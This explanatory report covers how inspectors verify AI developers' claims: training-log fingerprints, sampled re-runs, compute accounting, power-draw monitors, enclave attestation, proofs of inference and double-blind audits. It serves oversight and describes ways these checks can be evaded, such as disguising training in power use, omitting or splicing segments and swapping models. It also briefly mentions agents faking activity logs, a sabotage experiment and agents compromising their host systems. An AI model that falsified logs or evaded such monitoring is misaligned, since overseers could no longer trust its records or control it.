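A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called the file's hash. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A company can publish the hash of a training log today and show an inspector the log next year. If the inspector computes the same hash, the company has not changed the log since publishing the hash.

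A Merkle tree lets a company prove that a record belongs to a large collection without revealing the other records. The company hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, called the root, which it publishes. To show an inspector one record out of a million later, it hands over that record and about 20 intermediate hashes. The inspector uses these to recompute the root and checks that it matches the published one.

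*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what a developer could sign and tie to one exact model file: dataset versions, training scripts, software environment, settings, type of chip and a checksum of the logs. This adds very little overhead at any model size, but a fingerprint doesn't show whether the original record was true. In *FlashProve-Next*, a proposal for checking models' replies, Song (2026) objects that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect. When OpenAI's agents faked activity logs, hourly fingerprints of those logs would have exposed later edits, but not entries that were false from the start.

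### Re-running a random sample

An inspector can test whether a training record is true by re-running part of the recorded work. In *SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying deep-learning experiments, the developer divides the training run into short segments and saves the starting weights, the list of data used and the end weights for each one. The developer then hashes everything into a Merkle tree and records the root on a public ledger. After the root is recorded, a random draw selects the segments to check. For each one, the inspector loads the starting weights, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the recorded end weights.

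Suppose 5 percent of the 10,000 segments in a training run are false and the inspector re-runs 50 chosen at random. The chance that all 50 are true is about 0.95⁵⁰, or 8 percent, so the inspector has about a 92 percent chance of finding at least one false segment. Re-running 50 segments takes half a percent of the original computing, but the inspector also needs the training data and enough chips to hold the model.

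The randomness used to draw the sample has to come from outside the developer, after the fingerprint is published. A developer who drew the sample itself could keep redrawing until it missed every false segment, which would take only about 13 attempts on average. *SciCheck* suggests taking the randomness from the next block of a blockchain, because nobody can know that block's contents when the developer publishes the fingerprint.

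Sampling often misses rare falsehoods. If a developer disguised only ten of the 10,000 segments, perhaps the ones containing pirated novels, 50 draws would find one about 5 percent of the time. Getting back to 92 percent would take about 2,300 draws, nearly a quarter of the run. Small changes can also go undetected within the tolerance that any re-run needs. *OVIG* (2026), a study of training verification, explains that optimised training is hard to repeat bit for bit, so *SciCheck* measures how far the re-run's result is from the recorded one, relative to how far the segment moved the weights.

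The method cannot detect work that the developer leaves out of the record. If it trained for 12,000 segments and truthfully recorded only 10,000 of them, the inspector would find no false segments even by re-running all 10,000.

An inspector can also easily catch some omissions by comparing hashes of the weights, because each segment should start from the weights the previous one ended with. The first segment should start from random weights that the inspector can regenerate, and the last should end with weights that match the fingerprint of the model on sale. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer might join segments from different runs into one history, and recommends testing every segment with methods that need little compute. None of these tests detects work outside the chain. A developer could train a second model in secret, or use a secret model to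 write training text that the record then lists accurately. Microsoft's examiners had a similar difficulty with undocumented protocols.

Demonstrations still use models far smaller than the leading ones. *Training Witnesses* (Liu, 2026) combined quick tests of a model's behaviour during training with occasional re-runs, on models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The method can also establish whether the recorded data included a particular item. Shen and colleagues wanted a novelist to be able to ask something similar about her book, but this method covers only data that the developer recorded.

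### Counting the computing

To catch unrecorded work, an inspector needs to know how much the chips did in total. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a method called compute accounting, in which the developer supplies a checkable receipt for every job its data centres ran and the inspector adds them up. If the receipts account for the chips' full capacity, the developer had none left for a secret run. In the example, the 2,000 missing segments would leave a sixth of the chips' work unexplained.

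In practice, the totals don't match exactly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of recomputation, in which chips repeat some operations to save memory. A developer might declare a run of 10²⁵ operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and attribute the difference to recomputation. An inspector who accepted that explanation without checking would leave a third of the chips' work unexamined. If a company's chips performed 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, that third would be 10²⁶, the size of run at which the FRONTIER Act's duties begin. Re-running a few segments of the declared run on the same kind of chip would show how much recomputation they need.

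An inspector can measure a chip's electricity use without relying on the company's records. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, made a 23.4-hour recording of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. A monitor that had learned the pattern of idle time and inference flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows containing forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so an inspector would have to combine the signals. The monitor can also miss training without any warning if the operator secretly trains a model while the monitor is learning the normal pattern.

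Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the power use of a whole data centre. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each training step, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. With a full day of observation, the method still detected at least 87 percent of these disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing for the same result.

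Both studies distinguish training from running a finished model (inference). This would help an inspector check a site declared for inference only. At a site where a frontier developer openly trains models, the inspector would still have to work out whether a given run had been declared. A meter also can't reveal a data centre, or capacity rented abroad, that the inspector doesn't know about.

### Hardware that attests to its software

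A secure enclave is a sealed environment on a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how an enclave can show a distant user which software it is running:

1. The manufacturer builds a unique secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes each layer of software as it loads.
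3. The chip signs the hashes together with a random number that the user has just sent, so nobody can pass off an old answer as new.
4. The user checks the signature against the certificate and the hashes against those of the expected software, and only then sends any data.

Hardware attestation gives users a hash of the software a machine is running. They can use it to find out what the software does only if outsiders can rebuild the software from public source code and get an identical file. Otherwise, users learn only that the software has not changed.

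Attestation shows which software handled the data, but not whether that software has security holes. Users also have to trust the manufacturer's lowest layers of code, which are secret. Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to defeat the system. That assumption is safer for a bank renting a server than in AI, where one company can design the chips, run the cloud and develop the model. The ownership ties that worry competition officials therefore also weaken the evidence from hardware.

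Attestation requires little extra computing, which Trask and colleagues put below 5 percent. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) reviews tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters and traces most of the slowdown to encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the GPU. Companies already use attestation commercially. The Hacker News' *Google Launches 'Private AI Compute'* (2025) describes a service that runs Gemini models on attested servers to keep users' data private, even from Google. However, those servers check one another against Google's internal reference values, so an outside inspector can verify less than with public code.

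### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need to trust the chip maker. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its weights, generates a reply, and then produces a file that anyone can use to confirm that the fingerprinted model gave that reply. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the file reveals nothing else about the weights.

A checker can verify a computation without repeating it. Most of a language model's work is multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns takes a trillion multiplications by the ordinary method. To check a claimed product C of tables A and B, the checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and compare A × (B × *r*) with C × *r*, which takes only about 300 million multiplications. A wrong product would almost certainly fail this test. Proof systems combine many such random tests after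 the provider has committed to all its intermediate results.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, the largest demonstration, on 2 November. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) covers longer texts and entire replies on a smaller model, but its proofs are not zero-knowledge. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) saves time by checking only one sampled path through the computation. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies zero-knowledge proofs to training.

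| System | Largest model | Time to produce a proof | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's FlashProve | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active at a time | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) | Requests of at most 1,024 tokens |
| Solberg's Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens, or 6.4 cents | About 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights |
| *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | 7 billion | About 6 milliseconds | Checks a sample, and each proof reveals some weights |
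| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion | 130.6 seconds for 512 tokens | Frontier training runs process trillions of tokens |

FlashProve is a large advance over an earlier system, VerInf, which took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). However, Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that proving a text still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as processing it normally. Proving every reply would therefore be infeasible for a commercial service, but proving one reply in a thousand, chosen at random afterwards, would add only about 7 to 9 percent to GPU time.

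The proofs require exact arithmetic, but GPUs normally round their results in ways that depend on details such as how many requests they process together, so the same model can answer the same question differently. FlashProve and Sable avoid this by proving a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Solberg found that the whole-number version of a 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference fully matched FlashProve's whole-number model. A failed proof is therefore evidence of cheating only if the provider had promised to serve the whole-number version. Ticong adds that customers need to get the model's fingerprint from someone other than the provider.

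Song tries to avoid the mismatch by checking samples of the ordinary computation and allowing for rounding. The chance of catching a cheat is 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ, where σ is the share of bad computation and *k* is the number of samples. This is the same formula as for training segments. With Song's default settings, a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work.

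These proofs show that a reply came from a particular model, which lets an inspector check that customers are using the same model that was tested for safety, though they don't prove that the model is safe.

### Measuring service from outside

Outsiders can test some claims without the company's help. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) evaluates ways to detect a provider that secretly swaps in a cheaper model, including statistical comparisons of replies and benchmark scores. It tests them against providers that swap models only some of the time or evade benchmarks, and discusses secure hardware as a way to get firmer proof. *API-TAIL* (2026) detects providers that divert some requests to another model, using only the text of the replies and a small number of queries. It looks for the few replies that the advertised model would hardly ever write. These distinguish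 diversion from honest differences in settings, which shift all replies a little.

To test a claim of equal service, an auditor must send matched requests like those in the Neutral Inference proposal. Suppose replies take two seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second. The auditor then needs about 175 requests through each channel to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent gap in average response time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a 5 percent gap takes about 1,570 requests per channel. Comparing the slowest requests takes a larger sample, but the number of requests needed does not justify tolerating a gap as wide as 15 percent.

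The company's own assistant may not use the public channel, in which case the auditor needs permission to send requests through the internal one. A company that recognises the auditor's accounts can also give those accounts better service than other customers get. If the auditor does measure a gap in service, the measurement doesn't show whether the company caused it deliberately.

Publishing fingerprints of queue records could help with the last problem. A rule could require a cloud company to publish an hourly cryptographic fingerprint, called a Merkle root, of its records of who asked for chips, when they asked and when they got them. Each developer could then demand its own entries and compare them with its own logs, which would reveal any missing entry. Training records lack this safeguard. An auditor would still have to check the entries for the company's own model team, which has no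 reason to complain. This scheme is untried, and it would be easier to apply to large reservations of chips than to billions of short requests.

### Keeping secrets during an audit

An audit could expose the developer's weights and the evaluator's test questions. The questions lose their value if the developer trains on them, even by accident.

Trask and colleagues use an enclave to protect both the developer and the evaluator. Both check the enclave's signed hashes. Then, over encrypted connections, the developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions. The two parties must approve the code before it runs. Each may redact parts of its own code, but the enclave restricts those parts to a list of operations that cannot send data out. At the end, the evaluator receives the overall results and the enclave shuts down.

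Google announced the first double-blind test of a company's confidential model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on 27 August 2026 in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. The evaluation institute AVERI tested the model with private questions from MLCommons, a benchmark consortium, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that a 2024 trial by the UK institute and Anthropic had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. The 2026 pilot was a step forward because both sides risked real secrets. But Flash Lite was one of Google's smaller and older models, so the pilot is weak evidence that companies would trust an enclave on another firm's premises with their most valuable weights.

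The developer supplies the weights, so a result applies to the public model only if the weights in the enclave have the same fingerprint as the weights used to serve customers. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposes publishing signed results in a public registry, where customers could check whether the model they are using passed. Overall scores also suit benchmarks better than investigations. In the sabotage experiment by Treutlein and colleagues, the human auditor succeeded by reading the worst conversations, which the averages had obscured. Code that released whole conversations from the enclave would need the developer's approval.

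People still have to read incident logs and internal messages, which an enclave can protect only in part. For these, auditors depend on older safeguards such as locked rooms, vetted staff and limits on copying. Auditors' own systems must also be secure. On 1 October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published an update on security changes to its frontier evaluations and the work that remained. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research programme involving the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, and lists threats that include theft of weights and AI agents that compromise the systems they run on.

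Enclaves could also ease the FTC staff's worry that cloud companies learn their customers' secrets. Anthropic describes confidential inference, which makes data readable only inside verifiably trustworthy servers, as a way to protect both model weights and users' data. A developer could use it to run a model on a competitor's cloud without exposing either. The competitor would still see how much computing the developer bought and when, and could still make the developer wait for it.

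### Policing a separated firm

After separation, inspectors would still have to look for arrangements, such as profit shares and exclusive contracts, that restore a cloud company's motive to favour one developer. There are far fewer of these than requests for computing. Three cloud companies and ten developers make 30 pairs, so inspectors could read every contract instead of a sample. Contracts change over months, not hours, and accountants and lawyers already know how to examine them. Missing one would also matter less, since a partial stake gives a weaker motive than full ownership.

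Omission is still a problem, and in one respect it is worse, because a secret agreement that gives a favoured developer first call on new chips benefits both parties and neither has a reason to reveal it. A developer stuck in a slow queue, by contrast, knows that it is waiting and wants somebody to investigate. Favours may also leave no trace in audited accounts, as profit shares do.

A ban on owning both kinds of business also requires somebody to decide where one ends and the other begins. Judge Harold Greene supervised the Bell breakup decree until Congress replaced it in 1996, and the regional companies repeatedly asked for permission to enter businesses it had closed to them. AI would produce similar disputes that no measurement can settle, such as whether a cloud company that adapts an open model for a customer is building AI systems, or whether a developer that rents out spare chips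 is running a cloud.

After a breakup, an independent developer would still have to show what it trained on, what its tests found and which model it serves, and checking these safety claims would cost just as much. Separation would make compute accounting somewhat easier, because a cloud company with no stake in the developer would hold a second set of records. Google keeps both sets when it trains Gemini on its own chips. A supplier might still overlook a discrepancy to keep a large customer, but falsifying the total would require both companies to go along with it.
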